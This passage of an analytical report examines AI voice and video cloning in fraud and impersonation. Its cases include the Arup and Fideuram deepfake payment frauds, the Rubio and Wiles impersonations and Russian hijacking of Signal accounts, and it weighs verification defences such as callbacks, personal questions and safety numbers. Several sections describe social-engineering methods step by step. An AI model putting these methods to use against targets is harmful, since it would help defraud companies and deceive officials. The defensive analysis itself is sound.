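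| Threats to Iranian officials, 2025 | More than 20 officials | Israel, openly | Nothing to expose | No known senior defections |
| Home Front Command calls, apparently 2025 | Dozens of reports | The Israeli military | About a day | None reported |
| BadeSaba alerts, 2026 | Possibly millions | A prayer app | Evident from the wording | No reported defections |
| Korean evacuation order, 2017 | A handful of known recipients | The US military | Within an hour | Recipients alerted the authorities |
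| Zelensky deepfake, 2022 | The general public | The president | The same day | No known surrender |
| Zaluzhny deepfakes, 2023 | The general public | The commander-in-chief | Soon after they spread | No known mutiny |

The more people a forger contacts, the more likely it is that someone will report the forgery. Suppose each recipient has a 5 per cent chance of recognising and reporting it. If the forger calls 40 officers, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 per cent. The real figure would be lower if the officers all tended to miss the same signs, and higher if they talked to one another. A public video is practically certain to be reported, because the person being imitated will hear about it.

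However, a report helps only if the warning reaches the other recipients in time. The Korean hoax was over in less than an hour, which was soon enough for an evacuation that would have taken days but would have been too late for commanders on their way to a bunker. A forger who calls 40 officers within two minutes and needs only ten minutes of inaction can succeed even if one of them raises the alarm.

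Mass messages can succeed with a very low response rate. If one person in 10,000 acted on an alert that reached 5 million phones, 500 people would act. But they would be scattered across the country, and most would not be soldiers. A few well-chosen calls are more useful than millions of alerts for stopping particular troops on a particular night.

Mass messages also tend to be less believable, because the same wording has to suit every recipient. A targeted call can mention the unit's position, its commander's name and what happened that afternoon. Software now makes it practical to tailor calls to many more targets, although each call still adds to the risk of exposure.

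There is little evidence about the effects of either targeted orders or mass messages. The best-known targeted case may not have involved a forged order, and for the mass messages there are counts of downloads, views and complaints but no study of what recipients did. Publicity also skews the comparison, because a fake video of a president surrendering becomes widely known, while a unit that obeyed a false telephone order would have good reason to keep it secret.

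### What it costs to give up the telephone

Iran began taking phones away from its officials before the 2025 war, mainly because Israel could use them to find people. After Israel blew up thousands of pagers carried by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group allied with Iran, in September 2024, Iran barred many officials in sensitive jobs from using smartphones, social media and messaging apps.

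The ban did not at first cover their bodyguards, who carried phones and posted on social media. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had ordered large security details for senior figures, which gave Israel more people to track. The New York Times reported that Iran extended the restrictions to the guards after the first day's killings and gave them walkie-talkies. But somebody still carried a phone to a meeting of the Supreme National Security Council on 16 June, in a bunker 100 feet underground. Israel found the meeting by hacking bodyguards' phones and dropped six bombs on the entrances. The officials inside survived, but several guards waiting outside were killed.

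The next day, the Guards' cyber command told officials and their teams to stop using any device connected to a public network, according to The National's *Iran bans officials from communicating on public networks*. Such a ban also gives some protection against forged orders, because a general without a mobile phone cannot receive a Mossad threat or a call in his commander's cloned voice on it. But he also loses the easiest way to check with his commander when an order reaches him by another route. Walkie-talkies don't solve the problem, because their users often know each other only by voice and call sign.

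Khamenei stopped using electronic communications and spoke to his commanders mostly through one trusted aide, according to Fassihi's *Sheltering in a bunker, Iran's supreme leader names potential successors*. A commander who recognizes the aide has better evidence that an order is real than one who hears a voice on the telephone. But he must also trust the aide to repeat the order faithfully, and he cannot easily check with Khamenei. The Turkish plotters exploited this kind of trust in 2016, when General Akar's aide lured the commander of the land forces to headquarters. Sending an aide also takes longer than telephoning, and if he dies or disappears, the commanders may not know whom to believe.

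Khamenei had given up electronic devices, but Israel still killed him in the 2026 war. It found him through hacked traffic cameras, the senior defence official told NPR.

By the end of March 2026, Iran's surviving leaders were struggling to communicate. JNS's *US-Israeli strikes ‘fractured’ Iranian leadership* (2026), relaying a New York Times report based on American and other Western intelligence, says officials were increasingly reluctant to use phones or messaging systems. Confusion and mistrust had spread among them, and military and civilian leaders coordinated less well. This intelligence came from governments at war with Iran or allied with its enemies. Much of the damage must have come from the strikes, which had killed several dozen top officials and their deputies, and American cyber operations had disrupted Iran's communications from the start of the war. It is therefore impossible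 to say how much of the confusion came from avoiding phones.

Iran could keep fighting because its regional commanders were able to launch missiles and drones without orders from Tehran. Killing their superiors or cutting their communications was therefore less likely to stop them. But their independence also made a genuine order to stop harder to enforce. If Tehran had agreed to a ceasefire that month, it would have had to convince commanders who were used to acting alone and had good reason to suspect that an order to hold fire came from Israel.

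## Cloned executives and fraudulent payment orders

There is no confirmed case of a soldier obeying an order in a cloned voice, but employees of several companies have obeyed such instructions. In CEO fraud, a criminal poses as a senior executive and gets a subordinate to send money, typically for an urgent and secret deal. Like a duty officer who gets an unexpected call from his brigade commander, the subordinate is used to doing what his superior tells him, and the secrecy gives him a reason not to check with others.

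Payment fraud also leaves better evidence than a forged military order. Banks record the time and amount of every transfer, and a company that has lost millions has good reason to go to the police. A battalion that stays in barracks because of a forged call may never learn that the call was fake.

### Fifteen transfers in Hong Kong

The London-based engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to a fraud in January 2024. According to the South China Morning Post, the fraud began in the middle of the month, when a finance employee in the Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The message mentioned a secret transaction, and the employee suspected phishing.

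He then joined a video conference with what looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, but everyone else on the call was a deepfake. The call made him drop his doubts, according to police cited in *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024), a University of Hong Kong notice to staff and students. The police told Hong Kong's public broadcaster that the fraudsters had worked from publicly available video and audio, Business Insider India reports.

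Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. He later realised that he had been paying criminals. By the time the police received a report on 29 January, the money was gone, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong* reports that Arup confirmed the fraudsters had used fake voices and images, but said they had not compromised any of its internal systems. They apparently didn't need to, because they brought the employee onto a channel of their own and impersonated people he knew.

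He doubted a written message, and talking to the supposed sender is a sensible way to check one, but the fraudsters had staged the meeting too. The other colleagues in the meeting probably made the fraud more convincing, because a secret transaction looks less suspicious when several familiar people already know about it, and a chief financial officer is harder to question in front of others who seem to accept what he says.

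The employee may also have treated each face as independent confirmation. Suppose a deepfake of a colleague has a one in ten chance of fooling him. If three deepfakes were independent, all three would fool him only one time in a thousand. But the same people made all of them, probably with the same software, and someone who misses its flaws in one face will tend to miss them in the next. The real chance is therefore much closer to one in ten. A duty officer who asks a neighbouring battalion about a forged order can likewise mistake its answer for independent confirmation.

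The Hong Kong police said they had never seen a fake video conference in this kind of fraud before, so the employee had little reason to think anyone could fake a whole meeting.

### The book that Vigna recommended

A Ferrari executive was more careful later that year. He received WhatsApp messages that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but he became suspicious because they weren't from Vigna's usual number, according to Motor1. Someone then telephoned him, imitating Vigna's voice very well. According to ITPro Today's *Ferrari Narrowly Dodges Deepfake Scam Simulating Deal-Hungry CEO*, a reprint of Bloomberg's report, the caller said he was using another phone because the matter was confidential. He said a deal might run into problems connected with China, and he needed the executive to arrange a currency hedge, which protects against changes in exchange rates.

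The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the intonation. He apologised, said he had to identify the caller, and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The caller hung up. According to Fortune (2024), the book was Alberto Felice De Toni's *Decalogue of Complexity*. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the call, and Ferrari declined to comment.

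The same question would probably have worked at Arup, no matter how many colleagues appeared on screen. The executive chose it himself, so the fraudsters could not prepare an answer as they had prepared their story about China.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* says that only Vigna could answer the question. The executive could answer it too, and so could anyone who had read the recommendation if Vigna sent it in writing. A personal question is therefore unsafe if an impostor can get access to a record of the answer.

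Questions about recent facts are usually safer than questions about old ones. A thief who copies a mailbox in March gets years of earlier messages but nothing from April, unless he keeps his access. If there is a 2 per cent chance each month that someone copies an executive's messages, the chance that a thief has a fact that has been in the mailbox for five years is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or 70 per cent, compared with about half a per cent for a fact from this week. Questions about a first posting are poor choices for the same reason.

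A thief who can still read the mailbox is harder to stop, because software could find the book's title there within seconds. The answer would then be reasonably safe only if the two people had said it aloud, with no phone or meeting software recording them. The question also needs many possible answers, since an impostor can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question half the time. It should be new each time, because an impostor who fails knows what to look up before calling again.

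Real executives also forget things, so a wrong answer to a verification question should lead to a callback rather than an accusation, especially when the caller may be a senior officer.

### The $129 million indictment

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. They accuse the three men and others of taking about $129 million from companies around the world. *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the alleged scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026 and targeted thousands of victims.

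Prosecutors describe a method with two impostors, one posing as a chief executive and the other as a lawyer. An employee who could approve large transfers received an email through an electronic-signature service, apparently from his chief executive, with a confidentiality agreement to sign. The fake chief executive often followed up with a telephone or video call. He referred the employee to the fake lawyer, supposedly at a major firm, who eventually said where to send the money. The fake lawyers used real lawyers' names, so an employee who looked one up would have found a real person.

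The second impostor appeared to vouch for the first and discouraged the employee from checking. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, Brinsa's commentary on the indictment, treats a handwritten script called "Lawyer Call" as the most telling item. Prosecutors attribute the script to Soall. If an employee asked whether anyone else had signed the agreement, he was to reply that the chief executive had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. After that, even asking a colleague privately would have felt like going behind the chief executive's back.

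No court has ruled on these allegations. Police in Spain and Britain arrested the three men between June and September, and the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) lists their extradition as pending. Prosecutors mainly accuse Hazan and Sheetrit of laundering the money. Sheetrit's lawyers say he had nothing to do with the scheme. A New York court convicted Hazan of conspiracy to commit bank fraud in 2008, but that does not prove the new charges.

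The department's announcement calls the technology "super intelligence", a term that usually means an AI far more capable than people, but Brinsa notes that the indictment refers only to artificial intelligence. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes AI that copied the chief executive's voice and sometimes his face. Kapko writes that the group also used it to imitate lawyers. But if the charges are right, people still did much of the persuading, and Soall read some of his lines from paper.

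The six companies with the clearest reported losses together lost about $32 million, a quarter of the alleged total. The largest loss was almost $11.6 million, at a British financial technology company. Kapko also lists $2.8 million from a New York investment firm, but *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that the firm's operations department stopped that payment after an employee had authorised it.

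### What the FBI counts

In business email compromise, criminals impersonate executives or suppliers, or take over their accounts, to obtain payments. The FBI puts losses from this fraud in 2025 at $3 billion. The bureau linked just over $30 million of that, about 1 per cent, to AI-written emails and voice cloning, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Across all types of fraud, Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $893 million.

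The FBI says its AI figures could be too low. Victims often can't tell whether a voice or an email came from a machine. The New York case also suggests an undercount. If the group took $129 million in 20 months, it averaged about $77 million a year, more than twice what the bureau linked to AI in the whole category for 2025. The comparison is rough because many of the victims were outside the United States and may never have complained to the FBI.

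Even if the true share is several times higher, most of these frauds probably still succeed without a cloned voice. Some employees will obey a plausible email without hearing their boss's voice, and officers who are used to getting orders by text message may do the same.

### Payment controls and how they fail

Companies have several ways to stop a fraudulent payment that an employee believes is genuine. The simplest is to call the supposed requester back on a number the company already has. Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, blames the New York losses less on the quality of the fakes than on procedures that let a convincing voice authorise a payment. With a mandatory callback, a convincing voice is no longer enough. Apart from the risk of dialling the impostor's own number, the main weakness is probably that an employee who has been told to keep the deal secret won't call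 at all.

A callback can also miss a fraud in which only the account number has been changed. If the company really is buying another firm, the chief executive will truthfully confirm the purchase. Brinsa therefore recommends that someone who was not on the original call confirm the account too, using information that the callers did not supply. He also wants companies to back an employee who holds a payment, even when the caller turns out to be the real boss.

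Dual approval requires a second person to agree before money leaves. In February 2026, criminals got past a second person at Fideuram, the private-banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. A man posing as Intesa's chief executive sent Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, a WhatsApp message asking for help with an urgent foreign acquisition. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026), an account based on a Milan court's seizure order, reports that Molesini noticed the unfamiliar number, but the sender's tone and references convinced him. References that a sender volunteers are much weaker proof than an answer to the recipient's own question, because an impostor mentions only what he knows.

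Then a lawyer rang to confirm the deal. Molesini knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognised his voice, but Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) reports that the fraudsters had cloned it. Emails with payment instructions followed. According to Williams, someone posing as the chief executive had separately messaged the head of finance, telling him to expect urgent and confidential requests from Molesini. The message seemed genuine when Molesini himself asked him to make the transfers.

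Suppose the fraudsters can fool each of two approvers one time in five. If the second checks independently, they will fool both one time in 25. If he relies on the first, or the fraudsters have already told him the same story, the chance rises towards one in five. At Fideuram, either man could probably have ended the fraud by calling the real chief executive. The New York investment firm did better because its operations department stepped in, although prosecutors have not explained what prompted it to.

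Fideuram sent €95 million in eleven transfers over three days. In Williams's account, a Portuguese bank that had received some of the money raised the alarm on the third day. Holding every payment for two days would have helped only if somebody at Fideuram had used the time to check it, because the Portuguese bank's warning would also have come two days later. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) instead reports that Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities.

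Payment limits mainly help to contain a loss. If a limit applies to single transfers, fraudsters can ask for more transfers, as they may have done at Arup, where the average was about HK$13 million. A weekly cap on the total sent to new recipients is harder to get round. But a company may need to exceed the cap to buy another company, so somebody must be able to lift it, and that person becomes the obvious target. Nearly €100 million was not an unusual sum for Fideuram, which manages €450 billion.

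### Where the comparison with military orders breaks down

Fraudsters can profit even if most of their attempts fail. If the New York charges are right, the group targeted thousands of companies and needed only a small share of them to pay. But a forger who wants a particular battalion to stay in barracks on a particular night can't switch to another battalion if the duty officer hangs up. The frauds show that intelligent, experienced people sometimes obey a cloned superior, but they are weak evidence of how often a given officer would.

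Training could make soldiers either more or less vulnerable to forged orders. Signallers learn challenge and reply, which few accountants have used, but soldiers also practise carrying out orders quickly and without argument. Fideuram's chairman was deceived even though he had presumably spent years around payment controls.

An officer may also have only minutes to verify an order, whereas the employee at Arup had about a week to call London. If the order is to stand down, the officer is already obeying it while he checks.

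The penalties for refusing a genuine order also differ. A soldier can be imprisoned, whereas an employee who refuses a payment order risks only his job, so the soldier is probably readier to comply. But military law sets out duties and defences in advance, while an accountant may not know whether the company will support her if she delays a payment the chief executive has ordered.

Banks can sometimes reverse a payment. Fideuram recovered about €53 million, according to Reuters, while roughly €36 million disappeared through foreign accounts and cryptocurrency. A commander can cancel a forged stand-down order in seconds, and the forgery does no harm if he does so before anyone needs the battalion. But if parliament falls while the battalion is standing down, cancelling the order won't reverse the loss.

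A false payment can also stay between two or three people, because they are told the deal is secret and nobody else may know. But the duty officer has to pass a stand-down order to his company commanders, who tell their own subordinates, and soon several hundred people know that they are staying in. Any of them might hear what is happening in the city and ask why.

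## Cloned officials on messaging apps and the telephone

Like the fraudsters who imitated chief executives, many impostors who pose as ministers and presidential aides want money, but some have sought access to other people's accounts or answers about policy. Their targets have included foreign ministers and senators. Several of these approaches came over Signal, a free messaging app that senior American officials have also used to discuss a military attack.

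### Voicemails from a false Marco Rubio

In mid-June 2025 someone created a Signal account with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov and posed as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* quotes a cable dated 3 July in which the department warned all its embassies and consulates about the impostor. The impostor had contacted at least five people outside the department: three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them received voicemails on Signal, and one received a text message suggesting they talk there. The department thought the impostor was probably using AI-generated voice and text to gain access to information or accounts.

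The Rubio impostor's display name was not a working email address, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the hoaxes had failed and were "not very sophisticated", in a report that Michigan Public also ran as *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials*. The State Department had some reason to play the matter down, and a foreign minister deceived by the voice would probably not have said so publicly.

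Much about the case is not public, including what the voice said, how closely it resembled Rubio's and who heard it. The authorities had not identified the impostor when the cable leaked and do not seem to have named anyone since. It is also unclear how he got the numbers of three foreign ministers. Biometric Update's *AI voice deepfake of US Secretary of State triggers global security alert* cites unnamed counterintelligence sources who suspected a leak from a government directory. But he could have got them from one official's hacked phone, as someone imitating another member of the administration apparently had a few weeks earlier.

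A voice clone is easiest to use in a voicemail, because the forger can redo the recording until it sounds right and the listener cannot interrupt with a question. But a voicemail gets the forger nothing unless the listener responds, and the forger then has to keep up the pretence in a conversation or by text.

### Other officials, and what the impostors wanted

The table lists the Rubio case and others from 2024 to 2026 in chronological order. The evidence that the voices were AI-generated is mostly statements from officials or police, who have not published the recordings.

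| When | Person imitated | AI voice? | What the impostor wanted | Known result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | Dmytro Kuleba, until that month Ukraine's foreign minister | Probably, with live video | A senator's views on policy | The senator ended the call |
| Early 2025 | Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister | Yes, according to investigators | Money | One victim paid about €1 million |
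| Spring 2025 | Susie Wiles, White House chief of staff | Officials believed so | Names for pardons, and cash | Some recipients replied |
| June 2025 | Marco Rubio | Yes, according to the State Department | Probably information or accounts | None, according to one official |
| 2021 to 2026 | Mexican judges, governors and other officials | Yes, in some calls, according to prosecutors | Money | Large sums, according to prosecutors |
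| October 2026 | An officer of a Florida sheriff's department | Yes, according to the sheriff | Presumably money | Unknown |

The impersonation of Kuleba came closest to military matters. Senator Ben Cardin, who then chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, received an email that seemed to come from Kuleba and joined a video call. The man on the screen looked and sounded like Kuleba, whom Cardin had met before. But he asked about the coming American election and pressed Cardin on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin found this out of character, ended the call and reported it. The State Department confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

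Cardin detected the impersonation from the caller's questions, not from any flaw in the picture or voice. If the caller had asked only about the missiles, Cardin might have answered, since Ukraine was openly asking for permission to fire them. The real Kuleba had left office about two weeks before the call, so even he no longer had the authority to speak for his government.

The people who imitated Crosetto telephoned some of Italy's richest business families and asked for money to ransom journalists supposedly kidnapped in the Middle East. The story was believable because Iran had freed a real Italian journalist only weeks earlier. ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025) lists Giorgio Armani and the head of Prada among those contacted. Massimo Moratti, an oilman and former president of the football club Inter Milan, made two transfers totalling nearly €1 million.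 He believed the Bank of Italy would pay him back, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

Besides cloning the minister's voice, the callers impersonated members of his staff and a general (LaPresse, 2025), who could vouch for him much as the fake lawyers allegedly did in the New York fraud case. Investigators later found the money in a Dutch account and froze it. ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* (2025) reports that they had two foreign suspects.

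In the spring of 2025, someone impersonating White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles wrote to and telephoned senators, governors and business executives. Wiles said someone had hacked the contacts in her personal phone, which would explain how the impostor knew whom to call. The impostor asked one legislator for a list of people President Donald Trump could pardon, according to Fox News' *FBI investigating efforts to impersonate WH Chief of Staff Susie Wiles*. The request seemed genuine at first. A chief of staff might really ask for such a list, and it would be easy to write.

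Other messages contained signs that the sender was an impostor. Legal Insurrection's *FBI Investigating Scheme to Impersonate Trump's Chief of Staff* (2025), which relays the Wall Street Journal, mentions a request for a cash transfer, broken grammar, a formal tone unlike Wiles's, and questions about Trump that she could have answered herself. The calls did not come from her number, and some messages arrived while she was travelling in the Middle East with Trump. A language model could have fixed the grammar and tone but not the unfamiliar number, which alone should have been enough to make people check. Some recipients still dealt with the impostor before Wiles warned them.

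FBI officials told the White House that they did not suspect a foreign country in the impersonation of Susie Wiles, according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI investigating messages sent to politicians from someone impersonating Susie Wiles*. The State Department noted that the Rubio case resembled an impersonation of senior officials that the FBI investigated in May, but the resemblance does not establish that the same person was behind both.

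In October 2026 Mexican authorities announced the arrest of a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, his wife, two of his children and a bodyguard. Prosecutors say the group had been posing as officials since at least 2021. Update Me's *Detienen a familia que usaba IA para suplantar funcionarios y extorsionar* (2026) describes the method. A supposed private secretary would call, ask for the victim's personal number and say that his superior would be in touch. The supposed superior then called, sometimes in a cloned voice, and said he had instructions from above to collect money for political operations, government jobs or contracts. The group also fabricated conversations between officials and forwarded them as proof.

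When a secretary announces the call, the victim expects it and is less likely to wonder why a judge or governor is phoning him. Aristegui Noticias' *Cómo un exfuncionario estatal de Michoacán montó con IA una sofisticada red* (2026) points out that the former treasurer knew how real offices worked. He also had a reason to insist on cash, because the banks had blacklisted him. In the Mexican accounts, he imitated judges and governors and took money from others, but Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026) describes the judges and governors as his victims. A judge has ordered the five to stand trial, but no court has convicted them.

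Cloned voices have also been used to target ordinary people. That same month, a resident of Osceola County, Florida, received a voicemail in a clone of Steve Moser's voice, one of a wave of calls about fictitious arrest warrants. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) calls Moser the sheriff but also quotes Sheriff Chris Blackmon, so Moser is probably one of Blackmon's officers. If so, a forger thought the voice of a middle-ranking county officer worth cloning, and military officers of middle rank, such as battalion commanders, may be targets too.

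Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the FBI also warned that fraudsters were using AI to imitate candidates. The warning was general, and *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) names no candidate whose voice was cloned, although its headline suggests that this had already happened to particular candidates.

None of these impostors is reported to have told anyone to move or hold back troops.

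### From one phone to the next

The FBI warned about people impersonating officials in alert I-051525-PSA on 15 May 2025, a month before the Rubio account appeared. The alert dated the campaign to April 2025. By December the FBI had traced the activity back to 2023 and added cabinet members, White House staff and members of Congress to the list of people imitated. The targets included officials' relatives and acquaintances.

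The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes the usual sequence. The impostor sends a text message about something the target knows well and almost immediately suggests moving to Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp. On the new app, he may ask about trade or security policy, offer a meeting with the president, or mention a seat on a company's board. Then he asks for something, such as a bank transfer, a copy of a passport or an introduction to a colleague. He may also ask for an authentication code, which lets him copy the target's contact list.

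A victim's contact list gives an attacker the next targets, their private numbers, and an acquaintance to imitate. A brigade's contact list could be as useful for forging military orders as a recording of the brigade's commander, because it would show who answers the telephone in each battalion.

The bureau received 32,500 complaints about people posing as government officials or agencies in 2025, up from 17,300 in 2024, according to FEDagent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025*. Reported losses were roughly $800 million, or about $25,000 per complaint. These figures include every kind of government impersonation, with or without AI, and mostly concern ordinary fraud victims. They don't count impostors who seek only information, such as a senator's views on missiles, because nobody loses money.

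### What Signal does and does not verify

Signal encrypts messages end to end with keys that only the sender's and recipient's devices hold, so neither the company that runs the servers nor anyone who intercepts a message can read it. Signal presumably encrypted the Rubio impostor's messages in the same way. The recipient of an encrypted message can be confident that it came unaltered from a device linked to a particular account, but he cannot tell from this who opened the account. Signal asks a new user to confirm that he controls a telephone number, then lets him enter any name.

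Signal's encryption may even have helped the impostor, because people associate the app with secrecy and important business. A foreign minister who knew that Rubio's colleagues used it had little reason to find the invitation odd. Since 2024, Signal has also hidden a user's phone number by default from people who do not already have it, so the minister may not have seen a number that could have aroused suspicion.

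The app lets two users check who holds the keys. It computes a 60-digit safety number from both users' keys and displays it on each phone. If they meet and the numbers match, each knows that he is writing to the other's real account and that nobody has inserted himself between them. They can scan a QR code instead of reading the digits aloud.

Few people compare safety numbers, because Signal works without the comparison and most users have never had a problem it would have prevented. The two people also have to meet or use another channel they trust. If they compare the digits over the same Signal call, an impostor can read out the correct ones in Rubio's voice, since his phone displays the genuine safety number for his own false account. The number normally changes when someone reinstalls the app or replaces a phone, so users get used to dismissing the notice of a change. A foreign minister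 hearing from "Rubio" on Signal for the first time would have no earlier number to compare.

A battalion could make much better use of Signal's safety numbers than ministers in different countries can. Its officers see one another regularly and could scan each other's codes in a few minutes before an exercise. An impostor account using the commander's name and photograph would then lack the mark that Signal puts on verified contacts. This would help only if the duty officer looked for the mark and called the commander whenever a safety number changed.

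### When the account is real

None of this protects against someone who takes over the commander's own account. *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts*, a joint warning from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA in March 2026, reported that Russian intelligence services had broken into thousands of individual accounts around the world. Their targets included current and former US officials and military personnel. The attackers sent messages posing as the app's support staff and asked users for their codes, and did not break the encryption.

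The attackers can get into a Signal account in two ways. If the victim gives them a verification code and PIN, they can move the account to their own phone and lock him out. He will probably notice, and his contacts may see an alert that his safety number has changed. If he instead scans a code or follows a link that they send, they can link their device to his account, just as people link a computer to their phone. They can then read his messages and write to his contacts while he goes on using the account. Linking a device does not change the safety number, so even an officer who has carefully compared the digits will see nothing wrong.

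A hijacked account is much more dangerous than a fake one. A forged order would appear in the same conversation as the commander's real messages, under his real name and number. The attackers can read those messages first, so they can copy his style and perhaps answer a question like the one that exposed the Ferrari impostor. If the recipient calls back through the same account, the call may also reach the attackers.

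By June 2026 the Russian services were also asking victims for the key that unlocks their Signal backups, according to the FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026). The key gives access to the account's old messages and keeps working even if the victim opens a new account with the same number. The victim has to generate a new key, but the attackers keep anything they have already downloaded.

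The victims in Germany included Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, a former vice-president of the country's foreign intelligence service, according to Bernhard's *Signal Phishing Attack* (2026). If someone with his experience can fall for a message from "Signal Support", a junior officer can too. Suppose each of 40 officers in a group chat has a 2 per cent chance of handing over access. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55 per cent, and one account is enough to read everything in the group. To give orders, though, the attackers need the account of someone the others obey.

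Hackers have taken over real accounts to deceive the owners' colleagues. On 17 November 2026, three journalists at the French newspaper Le Monde received invitations to a video conference about talks between Kyiv and Moscow. The messages came from the hijacked Signal profile of another European reporter, according to InternetUA's *Пов'язані з ФСБ хакери атакують акаунти європейських журналістів і політиків* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Le Monde's report. The investigative journalist Christo Grozev received a similar invitation in the name of a German colleague he had known for years. He opened the link in a protected environment and found mistakes in the English and bits of Russian. Western intelligence services link the hackers to Russia's security service, the FSB. When Google first warned about the group in February 2025, its main targets were Ukrainian soldiers.

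### The Yemen chat

American officials have been careless with Signal even when no impostor was involved. In March 2025 the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, accidentally added the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg to a group chat about attacking the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The group included Rubio, Vice President JD Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. About half an hour before the first aircraft took off, Hegseth posted the takeoff times in the chat. The affair contributed to Waltz losing his job, as CBS News notes.

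The encryption worked, but a journalist received the plans because someone had added the wrong account to the group. Waltz's phone had reportedly stored Goldberg's number under the name of a government spokesman. No one in the group seems to have noticed the extra member, although anyone could have checked the member list. The FBI and CISA now advise users to check their groups regularly for duplicate or false participants and to verify doubtful ones outside the app.

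Goldberg at first suspected that the chat was a hoax. He believed it was real only when reports of explosions in Yemen came in at about the time Hegseth had predicted. A battalion cannot check an order that way, because it would have to act on the order before events could confirm it.

The chat helped settle whether the attack would go ahead, though the pilots presumably got their orders through military channels. Vance had wanted to wait. A participant whose account showed only the initials "S M" then wrote that, as he had heard it, the president had given the green light, and the debate soon ended. The others probably knew whose account it was. A hijacker could have used it to write that the president now wanted to wait, without needing to clone anyone's voice.

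### Advice, code words and the law

The State Department told its staff to report impostors to its security bureau, warn people outside the department and ask them to notify the FBI. The FBI tells people to look for distorted hands and listen for odd word choices, but admits that AI-generated material is often hard to identify. Its more useful advice is to call the person back to verify a message, and to confirm any new number or account the same way. A foreign minister could have exposed the Rubio impostor by calling the State Department's Operations Center, which handles the secretary's calls day and night.

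The bureau also suggests that families agree on a secret word. An office could do the same, as long as the person receiving the call asks for the word and never says it first. A fixed word has the same weaknesses as any password, so the military's changing code tables are safer, but foreign ministers seem unlikely to carry them for calls from Washington.

A rule about what an office never does, such as the one Israel's Home Front Command has, works without a secret word. After fraudsters circulated an AI-generated video of a senior FBI leader, the FBI stated in 2026 that its online complaints centre never contacts people by telephone, email or social media. A brigade could announce in peacetime that it will never order a stand-down by messaging app. A duty officer who received such an order could then cite the rule and refuse, without accusing his commander of being an impostor.

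Posing as a federal officer is a crime in the United States, with or without AI. The law applies to anyone who does so and either acts in that role or uses it to demand or obtain something of value, and the maximum sentence is three years. In a Texas case with no mention of voice cloning, the US Department of Justice (2026) said that a woman accused of posing as a federal agent could get 20 years for wire fraud and another three for the impersonation. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so someone who imitates Rubio to learn about a government's policy risks a much shorter sentence than someone who asks for a bank transfer. A separate law on posing as a foreign official requires an intent to defraud and covers officials accredited to the United States, so it fits the Kuleba impersonation poorly.

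Prosecution can also fail when the person responsible is known. In January 2024 a Democratic consultant arranged robocalls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in a primary. Biometric Update reports that prosecutors indicted him and that the telephone company that carried the calls paid a $1 million fine for breaking caller-ID rules. A jury acquitted the consultant in June 2025. American courts are even less likely to punish foreign intelligence officers who stay in their own countries.

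In May 2025 the House of Representatives was considering a bill to raise the penalties for AI impersonation, according to NTD's *Malicious Actors Using AI to Impersonate Voices of Senior US Officials* (2025). The bill does not appear to have become law. If it is still pending when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

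## Experiments on recognising a cloned voice and obeying an unknown caller

Fideuram's chairman thought he recognised his lawyer's voice, while the Ferrari executive noticed something mechanical in his caller's intonation. News reports can't show which reaction is more common, because frauds that fail quickly are rarely publicised. Researchers have tried to find out by playing genuine and cloned voices to listeners. Two older experiments tested whether nurses would obey a doctor on the telephone without proof of who was calling.

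### Strangers' voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid ran two experiments for *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), one on whose voice people think they hear and one on whether they think it is real. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a commercial service, using only each speaker's recorded answers to the first two of 32 prompts. The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and the longest lasted 53 seconds.

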